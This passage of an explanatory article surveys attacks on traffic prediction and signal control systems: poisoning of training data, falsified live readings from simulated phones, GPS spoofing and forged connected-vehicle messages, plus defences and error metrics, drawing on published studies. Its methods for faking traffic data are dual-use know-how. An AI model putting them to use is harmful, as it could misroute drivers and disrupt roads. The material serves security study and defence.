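# Data poisoning, evasion and model inversion attacks on traffic prediction models, and the defences against them

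## How traffic prediction works and where attackers can reach it

Traffic prediction means estimating how fast traffic will move or how busy roads will be over the next few minutes or hours, or where a traveller will go next. Navigation services use these estimates to choose routes, and road agencies use them to set signals and manage congestion. Most modern systems learn patterns from months of past readings and apply them to current ones. The readings come from sensors in the road and from probe data, which are the positions and speeds that phones and vehicles report as they travel.

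An attacker can exploit this dependence on data in three ways. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, evasion alters the live readings fed to a finished model, and model inversion works back from a model's outputs to the records behind them. Traffic engineers began studying these attacks late. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* that most existing models assume benign data, allowing at most for some errors and biases.

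### From a detector to a decision

An inductive loop is a coil of wire under a traffic lane. A passing vehicle changes the coil's inductance, and a roadside controller uses this change to count vehicles and log the share of time a vehicle is over the loop. In California, the results go to the Performance Measurement System (PeMS), which belongs to the state's transport department, Caltrans. Caltrans says PeMS polls its detectors every 30 seconds, day and night, so a single loop should deliver 2,880 samples a day. Caltrans' *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source* reports nearly 40,000 detectors in the network.

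Those raw samples need processing before a model can use them. A single loop does not measure speed, and *Freeway Performance Measurement System (PeMS)* (Chen, 2003) describes how the software derives it from the other quantities, using an estimate of average vehicle length. The system also checks each sample and substitutes an estimate where one is missing or doubtful. Researchers then usually average the samples over five-minute windows. Each window contains ten samples, so one false sample shifts a simple average by only a tenth of its error, and an attacker who tampers with the raw samples has to keep falsifying them.

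Phone data passes through a similar chain, with shorter time windows. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a deployed model that takes the average speed on each stretch of road in 17 consecutive two-minute windows, together with averages for the same time of day and day of the week over the past 17 weeks. The model estimates travel times rather than future speeds, but its inputs and weak points are much like those of models that predict speed. The service works along a route piece by piece, and the predicted arrival time at one piece determines which prediction it uses for the next, so an error early in the route can carry forward.

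The last step in the chain is the choice of a route. *DuETA* (2022), on the arrival-time system at Baidu Maps, describes a navigation service that produces several candidate routes for a trip, and the system estimates each route's travel time for a given departure. A false slowdown on one candidate makes the others look better. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, simulates such an attack on Californian freeway data. The attacker lowered the readings along a five-sensor corridor and at the sensors next to it from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. An undefended model then forecast a jam at 31 mph. Five miles take about 4.4 minutes at the true speed and 9.7 minutes at the forecast speed. That increase is far above the 26% that Zhang considers enough to trigger rerouting, although this threshold is a judgement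 and was not tested on a live routing service.

### The forecaster and its road graph

A traffic forecaster is a function. Its input is a history window, meaning the last several readings from every sensor, plus a map of how the sensors connect. Its output is a prediction for every sensor at each of the next several time steps. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, a paper that set the pattern for much later work, write it in roughly this form, here with 12 steps on each side:

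[X(t−11), …, X(t); G] → [X(t+1), …, X(t+12)]

X(t) holds the readings of all the sensors at time t. G is the road graph, in which each sensor is a node and an edge joins two sensors that are close together by road. Li and colleagues give each edge a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the road distance and σ is the spread of those distances. They drop edges beyond a cut-off distance. Road distance is the right measure because two sensors on opposite sides of a freeway may be a few metres apart but record different traffic.

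Most current forecasters are graph neural networks, in which every node repeatedly combines its own values with those of its neighbours, using weights learned in training. Suppose sensors A, B and C stand in a row. After one round of combining, B's internal state reflects the readings at A and C. After two rounds, C's state also reflects A's readings, although no edge joins the two. Li and colleagues let information travel both with and against the flow of traffic, since a queue grows backwards from its cause. When they removed this exchange between sensors, the model's error on data held back from training rose sharply.

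False readings spread along the same edges. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) changed the speeds at 10% of the sensors in a Bay Area network by less than half. Accuracy in the morning peak fell by 60.4% at those sensors and by up to 47% at neighbouring sensors they had not altered. They also show that the squared change in the model's internal values is at most (λβC)^(2L)·ε²·η, where η is the number of altered sensors, ε the largest permitted change, C the largest number of neighbours any sensor has, and L the number of layers; λ and β describe the model's weights and activation function. This bound grows in proportion to the number of altered sensors and to the square of the largest permitted change. The actual damage may be well below the bound, but the formula shows why errors can spread more in a densely connected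 network with many layers.

A next-location model takes one person's earlier locations and predicts where that person will go next. Its training records are individual trails, so a leak can expose where somebody lives or works. A model that forecasts aggregate speeds generally reveals less about any one vehicle, because each reading combines many of them. The distinction is blurred in the Google Maps model. Its output describes a road, but Derrow-Pinion and colleagues built each training example from a single traversal of that road.

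### Measuring error

The standard score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between the predicted and recorded speeds. Suppose three sensors record 60, 50 and 40 mph and the model had predicted 58, 53 and 36. The gaps are 2, 3 and 4, so the MAE is 3 mph. If an attack pushes the third prediction down to 15, the gaps become 2, 3 and 25 and the MAE rises to 10 mph.

The damage is obvious with three sensors, but in a large network it can barely change the average error. If five predictions in a 325-sensor network are each a further 30 mph off, the MAE rises by less than half a mile per hour. Zhang therefore argues that researchers should report error at the attacked sensors, because an attacker who wants to clear one road does not need to raise the average error across the network. Many earlier studies reported only the average.

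Three public datasets recur throughout this research:

| Benchmark | Sensors | Area | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 207 | Los Angeles County | Speed, mph |
| PEMS-BAY | 325 | San Francisco Bay Area | Speed, mph |
| PeMS-D4 | 307 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flow, vehicles per 5 minutes |

The usual task on all three benchmarks is to forecast the next hour of traffic from the past hour, with each hour divided into 12 five-minute steps. On METR-LA, the model of Li and colleagues had an MAE of 2.77 mph at 15 minutes ahead and 3.60 mph at an hour, against 4.16 mph for averaging the same time slot in past weeks. On PEMS-BAY, where traffic is more regular, its errors were 1.38 and 2.07 mph. Later models have improved on these figures, which are given here as a guide to the normal size of errors. Errors on PeMS-D4 are measured in vehicles, so they can't be compared with those on the other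 two. All three benchmarks cover Californian roads, chiefly freeways, and the METR-LA readings date from 2012. It is unclear how far results on them carry over to city streets or to phone data.

### Where the three attacks fall

| Attack | What the attacker changes or learns | When | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Changes records in the training data | Before or during training | A model that stays wrong until someone cleans the data and retrains it |
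| Evasion | Changes live readings | While the finished model is in use | A wrong forecast at a chosen place and time |
| Model inversion | Changes no data; learns unknown values in the records a model was trained on or receives | While the model answers queries | Private information, such as a person's past location |

Wang and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a model that is just a line through two data points. An attacker who can move one point slightly tilts the line, which makes later predictions wrong. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Membership inference is a privacy attack with a narrower aim than inversion. It tries to determine only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In federated learning, where many parties train a model jointly without pooling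 their raw data, attackers can also use the updates that the parties exchange.

Papers use the term "data poisoning" differently. Here it means only corrupted training data, but Wang and colleagues also apply it to false data used in live decisions.

The distinction is less clear in practice because traffic systems store the data they receive. PeMS is both a live feed and an archive, so a false reading can serve as an evasion input and later become training data. In the Google Maps design, a false reading can also affect later inputs, because past speeds return to the model as weekly averages. If those averages weight every week equally, a reading that is 34 mph too low at 8 a.m. on one Monday makes the historical speed for that slot 2 mph too low for the next 17 weeks, even without retraining. False readings may also become training data quickly, since Liu and colleagues note that production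 models may update as often as every few hours.

### What the attacker knows and can change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, its inputs, and the correct answers. A black-box attacker has only the inputs and outputs, or a substitute model. Liu and colleagues define the intermediate, grey-box case as access to the model and its inputs but not to the correct answers. This case arises naturally in forecasting, because an attacker altering readings at 8:00 cannot know the true speeds at 8:30. Liu and colleagues therefore used the model's own forecast, with a little noise added, in place of the true speeds.

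Without the real model, an attacker can train a surrogate on similar data, design false readings that mislead the surrogate, and use them on the real system. The method depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. On PEMS-BAY, Liu and colleagues raised the MAE of a model called Graph WaveNet from 2.03 to 6.47 with white-box knowledge, from 1.98 to 6.13 with grey-box knowledge, and from 1.98 to 4.56 through a surrogate of a different design. Ignorance of the model cost the attacker something, but the error still more than doubled. (Percentages in this literature need care. The authors call the grey-box result a 67.8% degradation because they divide the rise by the attacked error; divided by the clean error, it is about 211%.)

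Zhang tested whether attacks transfer between every pair of five model designs on all three benchmarks. Attacks built on every surrogate raised the error on the targeted corridor, though by less than attacks with white-box access did. In a separate comparison, choosing sensors by their number of connections on the public road graph did the most damage in three of four settings. Keeping a model secret therefore looks like a weak defence against evasion. However, the surrogate and target used the same benchmark in each test, and an attacker with poorer data might do worse.

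Physical reach limits an attacker more. The perturbation budget represents this limit by capping how many readings the attacker may change and by how much. Liu and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of sensors, about 32 on PEMS-BAY, of up to 0.5 on speeds rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They describe such changes as imperceptible, which is hard to accept for half of the whole range. Zhang objects to both parts of this budget, arguing that control of a large share of a city's sensors is implausible, and that someone who does control a sensor can report any value the hardware permits and has no reason to stay close to the truth. Zhang's attacker therefore works on a small stretch of road, with readings that must agree with their neighbours and change smoothly over time. A defence that works under one of these budgets may fail under the other.

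### Faults and attacks

Bad data is normal in traffic systems. *Freeway Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Version 4* (Varaiya, 2004) reports that only 63% of 16,501 Californian loop detectors were working properly on 31 October 2003. Of the rest, 48% had a broken communication link and 29% had the detector card switched off. Smaller groups sent intermittent samples, implausibly high occupancy or near-constant values. PeMS runs daily statistical tests for these symptoms and fills in missing data, and Chen describes estimating a missing loop's values from those of its neighbours. The Federal Highway Administration, the US roads agency, describes such quality control as general practice in traffic management systems.

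These checks were built for accidental faults, where a loop goes silent or sticks at one value. An attacker can choose the location and time, and can supply readings that vary like real traffic and so pass a test for stuck values. Gap-filling can even help the attacker, because if a falsified loop is next to a dead one, an estimate based on neighbours copies part of the error to the second location. Good performance with missing data is therefore little evidence that a forecaster can handle data designed to mislead it.

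## How false readings enter traffic data

Traffic data comes from phones, drivers' reports, roadside detectors and, in a few places, messages that vehicles broadcast. To falsify a reading, an attacker has to control some point between the road and the database. Owning a phone or running software that imitates one may be enough to falsify phone data, but to falsify a roadside detector's readings the attacker has to get close to it or break into an agency's network. Studies of attacks on traffic prediction models often assume that the attacker controls some share of the readings, and how realistic this is depends largely on where the readings come from.

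### Simulated vehicles on Waze

Waze, Google's crowdsourced navigation app, estimates speeds from its users' phones and lets drivers report accidents, hazards and police. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested whether Waze would accept data from phones that did not exist. (This is a separate team from the one that wrote on data poisoning in 2024.) In a Sybil attack, one person operates many false identities.

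The researchers first used emulators, programs that imitate a whole smartphone, to send Waze false positions. A laptop could run only ten at once. They then worked out how the Waze app communicated with its servers and wrote small scripts that sent the same messages without imitating the rest of the phone. One server ran 1,000 of these simulated vehicles using 11% of its memory and 2% of its processor time. Waze had no reliable way to check a device's reported location.

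To keep real drivers out of the tests, the team chose rural roads with very few Waze users and worked in the early hours. They scanned the area continuously and stopped if anyone came near, which happened twice. They also chose areas with plenty of alternative routes. However, they could not detect drivers who had used Waze's option to hide from the map. Their university's ethics board approved the study.

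On an empty road, one slow simulated vehicle always produced a traffic jam on Waze's map. This held on the three Texan roads tested first and on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. A false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past, and Waze rerouted a user once a detour's estimated time was shorter. In the largest test, 1,000 simulated vehicles drove along a Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour. The jam appeared after five minutes and lasted until the test ended.

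Real drivers at normal speed would contradict such a jam, so Wang and colleagues also examined how Waze combined conflicting speeds. They sent a slow group and a fast group past the same point and inferred this rule from the speed on the map:

S = (S_large × N_large + S_avg × N_small) / (N_large + N_small)

N_large and N_small are the numbers of vehicles in the larger and smaller group, S_large is the speed of the larger group, and S_avg is the average speed of all the vehicles. Suppose three vehicles report 10 mph and one reports 65. The ordinary average is 23.8 mph, but the rule gives 13.4. If three report 65 and one reports 10, it gives 61.6. The rule therefore limits the effect of one odd vehicle on the map, but it lets whoever supplies the majority of vehicles control the result. Both groups in these tests were simulated, so the researchers did not show that false vehicles could outnumber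 the real drivers on a busy road. With 1,000 false vehicles per server, though, producing enough of them would probably not be the main obstacle.

False reports needed even fewer resources, since a single emulator could place an accident, hazard or road closure at any of more than 50 test locations. The event stayed on the map for about half an hour. Two consecutive "not there" responses removed it, but the attacker's other simulated vehicles could confirm the report to keep it on the map.

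The scripts could also follow people, because Waze showed users the positions of others nearby. In tests on a simulated target, the researchers captured 16 of the 18 positions it sent in downtown Los Angeles and 19 of 20 on a highway. They reported their findings to Google, and an update in April 2016 cut the location data the app sent by nearly a factor of ten, by their estimate. Waze said in its documentation that the change was meant to save energy. The researchers wrote that simulated devices remained a problem, and proposed detecting them by their lack of physical encounters with real phones. Waze may have closed some of these gaps in the roughly ten years since.

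### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which a handcart full of smartphones moved through Berlin and streets on Google Maps turned from green to red. He said in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that the cart held 99 phones, each running navigation with its own Google account and SIM card. The phones took him more than a year to collect, and he borrowed some from friends and rented the rest.

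The account of the 99-phone stunt rests largely on the word of the man who staged it. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) raised the possibility of a ruse, since he had explained little at first. Google replied publicly that it loved creative uses of Maps, "whether via car or cart or camel", but neither disputed the stunt nor confirmed it from its own records. A Google Maps engineer wrote that he believed the stunt was possible. The interview says that other people recreated the effect, in one case with only 20 phones, but does not identify them.

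Accounts conflict on smaller details. Weckert kept the date secret to protect the accounts he had used, but Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, give it as 1 February 2020. They also describe the phones as second-hand, as does the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*. These conflicts don't undermine the basic claim. It is less clear whether the cart diverted any drivers, because journalists reported only that it could have.

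Weckert also said that the jam disappeared if the cart stopped or a car drove past at normal speed. If he is right, one car outweighed 99 phones, whereas a majority rule like the one inferred for Waze would have kept the jam on the map. How Google Maps weighed the car against the phones is unclear. Google said it could already tell cars from motorcycles in some regions, and its fuller statement in Digital Trends listed users' contributions alongside phone locations as sources of its traffic data.

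### False satellite positions

An attacker can also falsify the signals that phones use to work out their position. Spider's Web's *Mapa pokazuje Królewiec, a jesteś w Warszawie. Nowa broń Kremla* (2026) distinguishes three techniques. Jamming drowns the weak satellite signal in noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing transmits imitation signals with false time and position data, which the receiver accepts because they are stronger than the real ones. Meaconing rebroadcasts genuine signals after a delay, with much the same effect as spoofing.

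Jamming mostly removes readings, whereas spoofing can create false ones. Raponi and colleagues describe an attacker who spoofs the phones of a crowd at a concert or an airport, so that they all appear on one street in another city. The attacker needs no phones or accounts of their own, and the phones' owners do not know they are taking part. Spoofing can also hide congestion, because the service loses its evidence of a traffic jam if the phones in it report that they are elsewhere.

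An attacker who controls a phone's software does not need a radio transmitter, because an app can supply a false position directly. Raponi and colleagues suggest that malware could do this on many infected phones at once, although that would take far more skill.

### False messages from connected vehicles

A connected vehicle regularly broadcasts its position, speed and heading to nearby vehicles and roadside equipment. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined what one dishonest vehicle could do to I-SIG, a signal control system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. In tests at real intersections, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6%.

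Every message carries a digital signature that proves which device sent it, but not that its contents are true. An attacker who tampers with their own vehicle can therefore send a correctly signed false position. The vehicle need not be in traffic. Chen and colleagues give the example of one parked at a nearby petrol station.

I-SIG collects the expected arrival times of all approaching vehicles and chooses the signal plan with the least total delay. Roadside computers are slow, so the default version plans only two stages ahead and has to fit all the vehicles from each direction into a single green period. If an attacker claims to be arriving very late, the planner holds the green light for a vehicle that doesn't exist while real ones wait in other directions. In simulated traffic, this raised total delay by as much as 68.1%. Since I-SIG normally cuts delay to 73.4% of what it would be without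 the system, the largest increase made delay about 23% worse than having no system at all (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

Planning five stages ahead largely removed this weakness when every vehicle broadcast its position, and the attack added only 4.8% to total delay. But it could take decades before every vehicle does this, and until then I-SIG has to estimate where the others are. It finds the farthest stopped vehicle in each lane and assumes a queue up to that point, with one vehicle every 6.56 metres. If an attacker reports a single false vehicle stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane, I-SIG therefore estimates a queue of about 30 vehicles.

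The attack on this estimate was much more damaging. With half the vehicles broadcasting and five-stage planning, a continuous attack raised total delay by 193.3%. Queues of left-turning vehicles spilled over and blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam in one run, about 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. These figures come from simulations based on the layout of a real intersection and an hour of traffic that the researchers filmed and counted there.

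Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had worked out how I-SIG makes its decisions. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control*. Their attacker listens to the messages that vehicles and signals broadcast and uses them to train a surrogate model, in this case a decision tree, to predict the signal timing. False messages designed with the surrogate still caused excessive delay. The harm was limited because separate hardware in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting green lights and enforces minimum and maximum green times.

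I-SIG is a controller, not a traffic forecaster, so the delay figures do not apply to prediction models. The amplification may still occur, because any system that estimates unseen vehicles from a few reported ones can exaggerate the effect of a false report in the same way.

### Roadside detectors and central databases

Attackers can't use fake accounts to falsify readings from inductive loops, but Zhang cites experiments in which electromagnetic interference made a detector register a vehicle that was not there, or miss one that was, without any contact with the equipment. The attacker still has to be near each detector, so a forecasting model that draws on hundreds of them may be hard to mislead except at a chosen spot.

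Opening a roadside cabinet or entering a traffic management centre gives an attacker more control. Huang and colleagues consider such attacks easy to discover because they require conspicuous physical access, and note that the equipment usually sits on a local network behind a firewall. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which traditional roadside devices had such weak credentials that attackers could easily take them over.

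Someone able to write to a central database could change readings from many sensors at once, including archived readings later used as training data. Zhang's objection to large attack budgets is therefore strong if the attacker has to visit sensors one by one, but much weaker if all the readings pass through one compromised server. The attacker would first have to break into that server, and the experiments on forecasters do not measure how hard that is.

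A traffic service can also import false data that a partner service's checks failed to catch. When Wang and colleagues placed false accidents and roadworks on Waze, Google Maps displayed them about two minutes later without verifying them, but their false traffic jams did not appear there.

### What an attacker might want

Raponi and colleagues identify two basic effects of false traffic reports. A false report of a jam leads drivers to avoid a road, which can clear it, while a false report of free-flowing traffic draws drivers into a real jam and makes it worse. Their examples include a shopkeeper who makes the streets around a competitor look blocked, and criminals who delay the police. They also consider an attacker who fakes jams on other streets to leave a particular driver with one attractive route, which the attacker knows in advance.

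Zhang lists similar motives: making a rival route look slow, clearing a road, or sending traffic past a chosen place. Chen and colleagues add political motives. These are researchers' suggestions, not findings about known offenders.

A false jam may also help sustain itself, because once drivers take another route, fewer phones remain on the road to report normal speeds. According to Weckert, his cart needed an empty street to create a false jam.

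### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Interference with satellite navigation signals already misleads drivers, mostly as a side effect of military activity. Globes' *Waze still leading drivers astray in north* reported in May 2026 that Waze was showing drivers in Israel as being in Lebanon, Jordan or the Mediterranean. The Israeli military was interfering with the signals to misdirect drones. JNS's *GPS jamming wreaks havoc for Israelis using location apps* described similar errors in 2024, and said that Waze had withheld traffic data for security reasons for several months after the war began.

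Interference in Poland grew sharply in 2026. 24tv.ua's *Дроны падают, корабли теряют ориентацию*, citing Poland's national telecommunications institute, reports large-scale disruption on about 70% of days in May and June. The disruption affected phones, city transport, and bicycle and scooter hire. Polish experts place the main source in Russia's Kaliningrad region, and Moscow says it is protecting itself from Ukrainian drones. The interference is deliberate in both countries, but there is no sign that anyone was targeting traffic services. It is also unclear whether phones showing the wrong location distorted the speeds shown to other drivers.

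Criminals have also spoofed GPS on American roads. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica report, describes thieves who targeted freight, not the traffic feed.

The recent cases of false information on Google Maps look accidental. In October 2026, *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) described alerts that stayed on the map for hours or days, particularly around Chicago. Fakti.bg's *Google Maps has started showing non-existent accidents* called a server error the most likely cause. It thought mass reporting by one user unlikely, because Google can hide new reports from an account that sends too many. Google had not publicly explained the alerts. Wrong map data can evidently disrupt traffic whatever its origin. In September 2026, a software fault sent drivers in Scotland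 off course, and *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reported days of serious traffic problems.

There appears to be no public record of a confirmed attack on the training data of a deployed traffic forecaster. This is only weak reassurance, since an operator might not notice such an attack or might choose not to disclose it.

### Cost, scale and traceability

| Way in | What it takes | Reach | What could identify the attacker |
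|---|---|---|---|
| Real phones on the road | Many phones and accounts, little skill | A few streets | Accounts, SIM cards, witnesses |
| Simulated phones | A computer and programming skill | Thousands of vehicles, anywhere | Accounts and network addresses |
| False user reports | One real or simulated phone | Any place on the map | The reporting account |
| Satellite spoofing | Radio equipment and moderate skill | Every phone in range | The transmitter's location |
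| Connected-vehicle messages | One compromised vehicle | One intersection at a time | The vehicle's certificate |
| Detector tampering | Equipment and physical proximity | A few detectors | Presence at the roadside |
| Central database | A break-in to an agency or company | Potentially the whole network | Access records |

The entries on phones and spoofing draw on a comparison by Raponi and colleagues, except on the cost of false reporting. They rate it as expensive because they assume it takes many phones, but a single emulator was enough in the Waze tests. The last column is mostly inference, because none of these studies tried to catch an attacker.

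Simulated phones are cheap and have wide reach, and Raponi and colleagues see little hope of tracing whoever runs them. The Waze tests suggest that part of the difficulty may be noticing the attack at all. All 1,000 simulated vehicles on the Texas highway connected from a single network address, an obvious warning sign, yet the researchers met no obstacle. Similarly, a vehicle's certificate can identify the sender of a false message only after someone has recognised that the message is false.

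## Poisoning the data a model is trained on

A false reading stored in an archive can do harm long after it was recorded, because the model is later retrained on it as if it were real traffic data. The harm often depends more on which readings an attacker changes than on how many.

### Leverage in a five-point model

Suppose a model has speed readings of 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 mph at times x = 1 to 5. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps to the points. Here the line passes through all five points with a slope of −5, so the forecast for x = 6 is 35 mph.

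If an attacker raises the last speed from 40 to 50 mph, the slope changes from −5 to −3 and the forecast becomes 43 mph. If the attacker adds 10 mph to the middle speed instead, the slope stays at −5, but the whole line moves up by 2 mph and the forecast becomes 37 mph.

The last point has more leverage, meaning more influence on the fitted model because of where it sits. Points near the ends can tilt the line, whereas the middle point can only lift or lower it. The forecast is in fact a weighted sum of the five recorded speeds, s₁ to s₅:

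forecast at x = 6: −0.4s₁ − 0.1s₂ + 0.2s₃ + 0.5s₄ + 0.8s₅

Because the earliest speeds have negative weights, lowering them raises the forecast. An attacker who could change every reading by up to 10 mph could add 20 mph to the forecast by lowering the first two readings and raising the other three. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel out.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Researchers usually describe poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

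Attacker: choose D to maximise G(θ(D)), subject to |D − D₀| ≤ δ

Victim: choose θ(D) to minimise the training error on D

D₀ is the clean data, D the poisoned data and δ the perturbation budget. θ(D) stands for the parameters the victim's model learns from D, and G measures how well those parameters serve the attacker. Every change to the data changes the fitted model, so the attacker has to predict how the victim will retrain.

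In the five-point example, the attacker can read the answer directly from the weights. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker works in small steps. In their 2024 study of poisoning in traffic estimation, Wang and colleagues first calculate how the fitted model would respond to a small change in each data point. They then move the most influential point slightly in the most useful direction, refit the model and repeat. They stop when further changes would gain little or break a constraint.

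G can express two aims. One is to do maximum damage, by making the poisoned model as different as possible from the clean one. The other is to produce a particular result, by picking a target model θ* and minimising the distance between θ(D) and θ*. In the five-point example, an attacker who wanted a forecast of exactly 38 mph would raise the last speed by 3.75 mph.

Much of the same team developed the second aim further in a later paper, *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems). They point out that an attacker who only lowers a model's accuracy cannot choose which mistakes it makes. Their example of a target is a classifier that labels trucks as bikes. A targeted attack may also be harder to notice, since the attacker can stop once the model reaches the target.

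### Why physical limits complicate the attack

Traffic models often include limits based on engineering knowledge. For example, a model that estimates the queue at a traffic light may accept only slopes that match a realistic rate of vehicles leaving the queue. Such limits can reduce the damage from poisoned data, but they also undermine the usual way of calculating an attack.

Suppose the operator of the five-point model caps the slope at −4. As the attacker raises the last speed, the forecast at first rises by 0.8 mph for every 1 mph added. When that speed reaches 45 mph, the slope reaches the cap. Raising the speed further can only move the whole line up, so the forecast gains just 0.2 mph for every 1 mph added. With the cap, raising the last speed to 50 mph gives a forecast of 40 mph instead of 43 mph.

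Most poisoning methods follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which G changes as each data value changes. At 45 mph the forecast has no single rate of change, because the rate is 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other. A gradient calculated as if the limit did not exist can point the wrong way. Without the limit, lowering the first speed raises the forecast by tilting the line. Once the limit holds the slope at −4, lowering the first speed only lowers the line, so the forecast falls.

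A semi-derivative avoids the problem by measuring the rate of change in one direction at a time. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the function G = x + 2|x|, where x is the attacker's change to the data and |x| is the victim's solution, the smallest y that is at least both x and −x. From the clean data at x = 0, G rises by 3 for each unit moved to the right and by 1 for each unit moved to the left. The two rates differ, so G has no gradient at zero, but an attacker who wants a large G can still compare them and move right, where G rises faster.

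For a real model, the researchers approximate the victim's training problem near the current solution with a simpler one that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Solving this simpler problem for a small change in the data shows how the fitted parameters would move. The calculation is valid if the constraints in force at the current solution are independent of one another and the training objective curves upwards in the directions they leave open, so that the model has one best solution nearby.

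### Lipschitz continuity as a bound on damage

A model's training is Lipschitz continuous if there is a finite number K such that

|θ(D) − θ(D₀)| ≤ K × |D − D₀|

for data close to the clean data. K is called the Lipschitz constant. It limits how far the fitted model can move for a given amount of tampering. The forecast in the five-point example obeys a similar bound with K = 0.8, if the changes to the individual speeds are added up regardless of sign. Ten mph of tampering can therefore move the forecast by at most 8 mph, however the attacker divides it among the five readings.

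Wang and colleagues (2024) show what can happen when K is very large. They fitted a line to ten simulated points, two of them outliers, and deliberately chose a negative penalty on large parameters, a bad setting that they say is not practical in real applications. K exceeded 20,000, and moving one point by one unit changed the slope from 1,960 to −206. They propose checking K and redesigning models where it is too large, though how to do that for a deep neural network is still an open question.

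A finite K does not make a model safe. All the models attacked in the experiments below were Lipschitz continuous, and an error of 8 mph could still change a route. K also differs from the earlier bound on neighbouring sensors, which concerns a finished model's response to live readings, so a model may resist one kind of tampering and be sensitive to the other.

### Queue lengths at a traffic light

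Wang and colleagues tested their attack on a model that estimates queue length from vehicles' travel times through a real intersection. The later a vehicle arrives during a red light, the less it waits, and the model fits a straight line to this decline in each signal cycle. The queue ends roughly where the line reaches zero delay, so the estimated length is proportional to −b/w, where b is the line's starting value and w is its slope.

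Flattening the line of delay against arrival time makes the queue look longer. Suppose the delay starts at 40 seconds and falls by one second for every second later a vehicle arrives, so the line reaches zero at 40 seconds. If an attacker rotates the line about its midpoint until the slope is −0.8, it reaches zero at 45 seconds, and the estimated queue is an eighth longer.

The simulated attacker tried to push the estimate as far as possible from its clean value. Altered vehicles had to stay in order and keep a minimum time gap, and the fitted slope had to stay within a plausible range. As the five-point example suggests, vehicles at the head and tail of the queue had far more influence than those in the middle. The attack lowered the travel times near the head and raised those near the tail.

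The researchers compared the semi-derivative attack with random noise, which was ineffective, and with two gradient attacks. The better gradient attack also picked the most influential vehicle at each step, and it kept pace with the semi-derivative attack until the 13th step, when the slope reached its limit. The semi-derivative attack then switched to raising travel times across the queue, and the error kept growing, though more slowly. The gradient attack did not adjust, and by about the 17th step it was reversing some of the error it had caused.

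Three standard defences failed to identify the altered data or correct the estimate:

- Huber regression, which limits the pull of points far from the line
- RANSAC, which fits many small random samples and keeps the line that most points agree with
- TRIM, a defence designed against poisoning, which repeatedly refits the model to the points closest to it

All three look for points that disagree with the rest. They probably work poorly against an attack that makes small changes in coordinated directions, because the line moves with the altered points. Independent data may be more useful, since *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023) reports that a simple anomaly detector worked against attacks on queue estimates when it had secure readings from roadside equipment.

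The wrong estimates also increased total delay at a simulated intersection whose signals responded to the estimated queues. The average increase was 8% under medium demand and 15% under high demand. Delay did not change under low demand because no queue formed. These increases are much smaller than those in the attacks on I-SIG, but the two sets of simulations used different controllers and different kinds of false data, so the difference is weak evidence about which system is safer.

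This experiment may also not represent the poisoning of a traffic forecaster well. The model learns a new line in every signal cycle, so the harm from one false travel time ends with that cycle, and an attacker would have to keep supplying false data. Poisoned training data could affect every prediction a forecaster makes until the forecaster is retrained.

### Telling cars from trucks

The second experiment in the 2024 study used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a boundary between two groups with as wide a margin as possible. The SVM separated cars from trucks using GPS data on how much each vehicle's acceleration and deceleration varied. When trained on unpoisoned data, it relied mainly on acceleration, which had a weight of −11.2, compared with −2.5 for deceleration.

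The attacker wanted the model to give both features equal weight. Altered values had to stay between the lowest and highest values in the clean data. The attack reached its target after slightly changing six data points, and the boundary shifted markedly. It reached the target much faster when it changed three points at each step instead of one. Random noise again had almost no effect.

Leverage takes a different form in an SVM, where only points on the margin or on the wrong side of it influence the boundary. A small change to the data for a truck well inside the truck group does not move the boundary, so an attacker who chose vehicles at random would waste much of the budget.

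The gradient attack progressed slowly and stopped after a few steps. It calculates its direction from the points that lie exactly on the margin, so when no points were left there, the calculated gradient was zero. The semi-derivative attack continued because it also accounts for the constraints that change as points move on or off the margin.

Equal weights are convenient for testing a method, but few real attackers would want them for their own sake. Misclassified vehicles could distort later traffic estimates, since trucks take up more space and move differently. Wang and colleagues expected such effects but did not simulate them for this model.

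### Fewer points or better hidden ones

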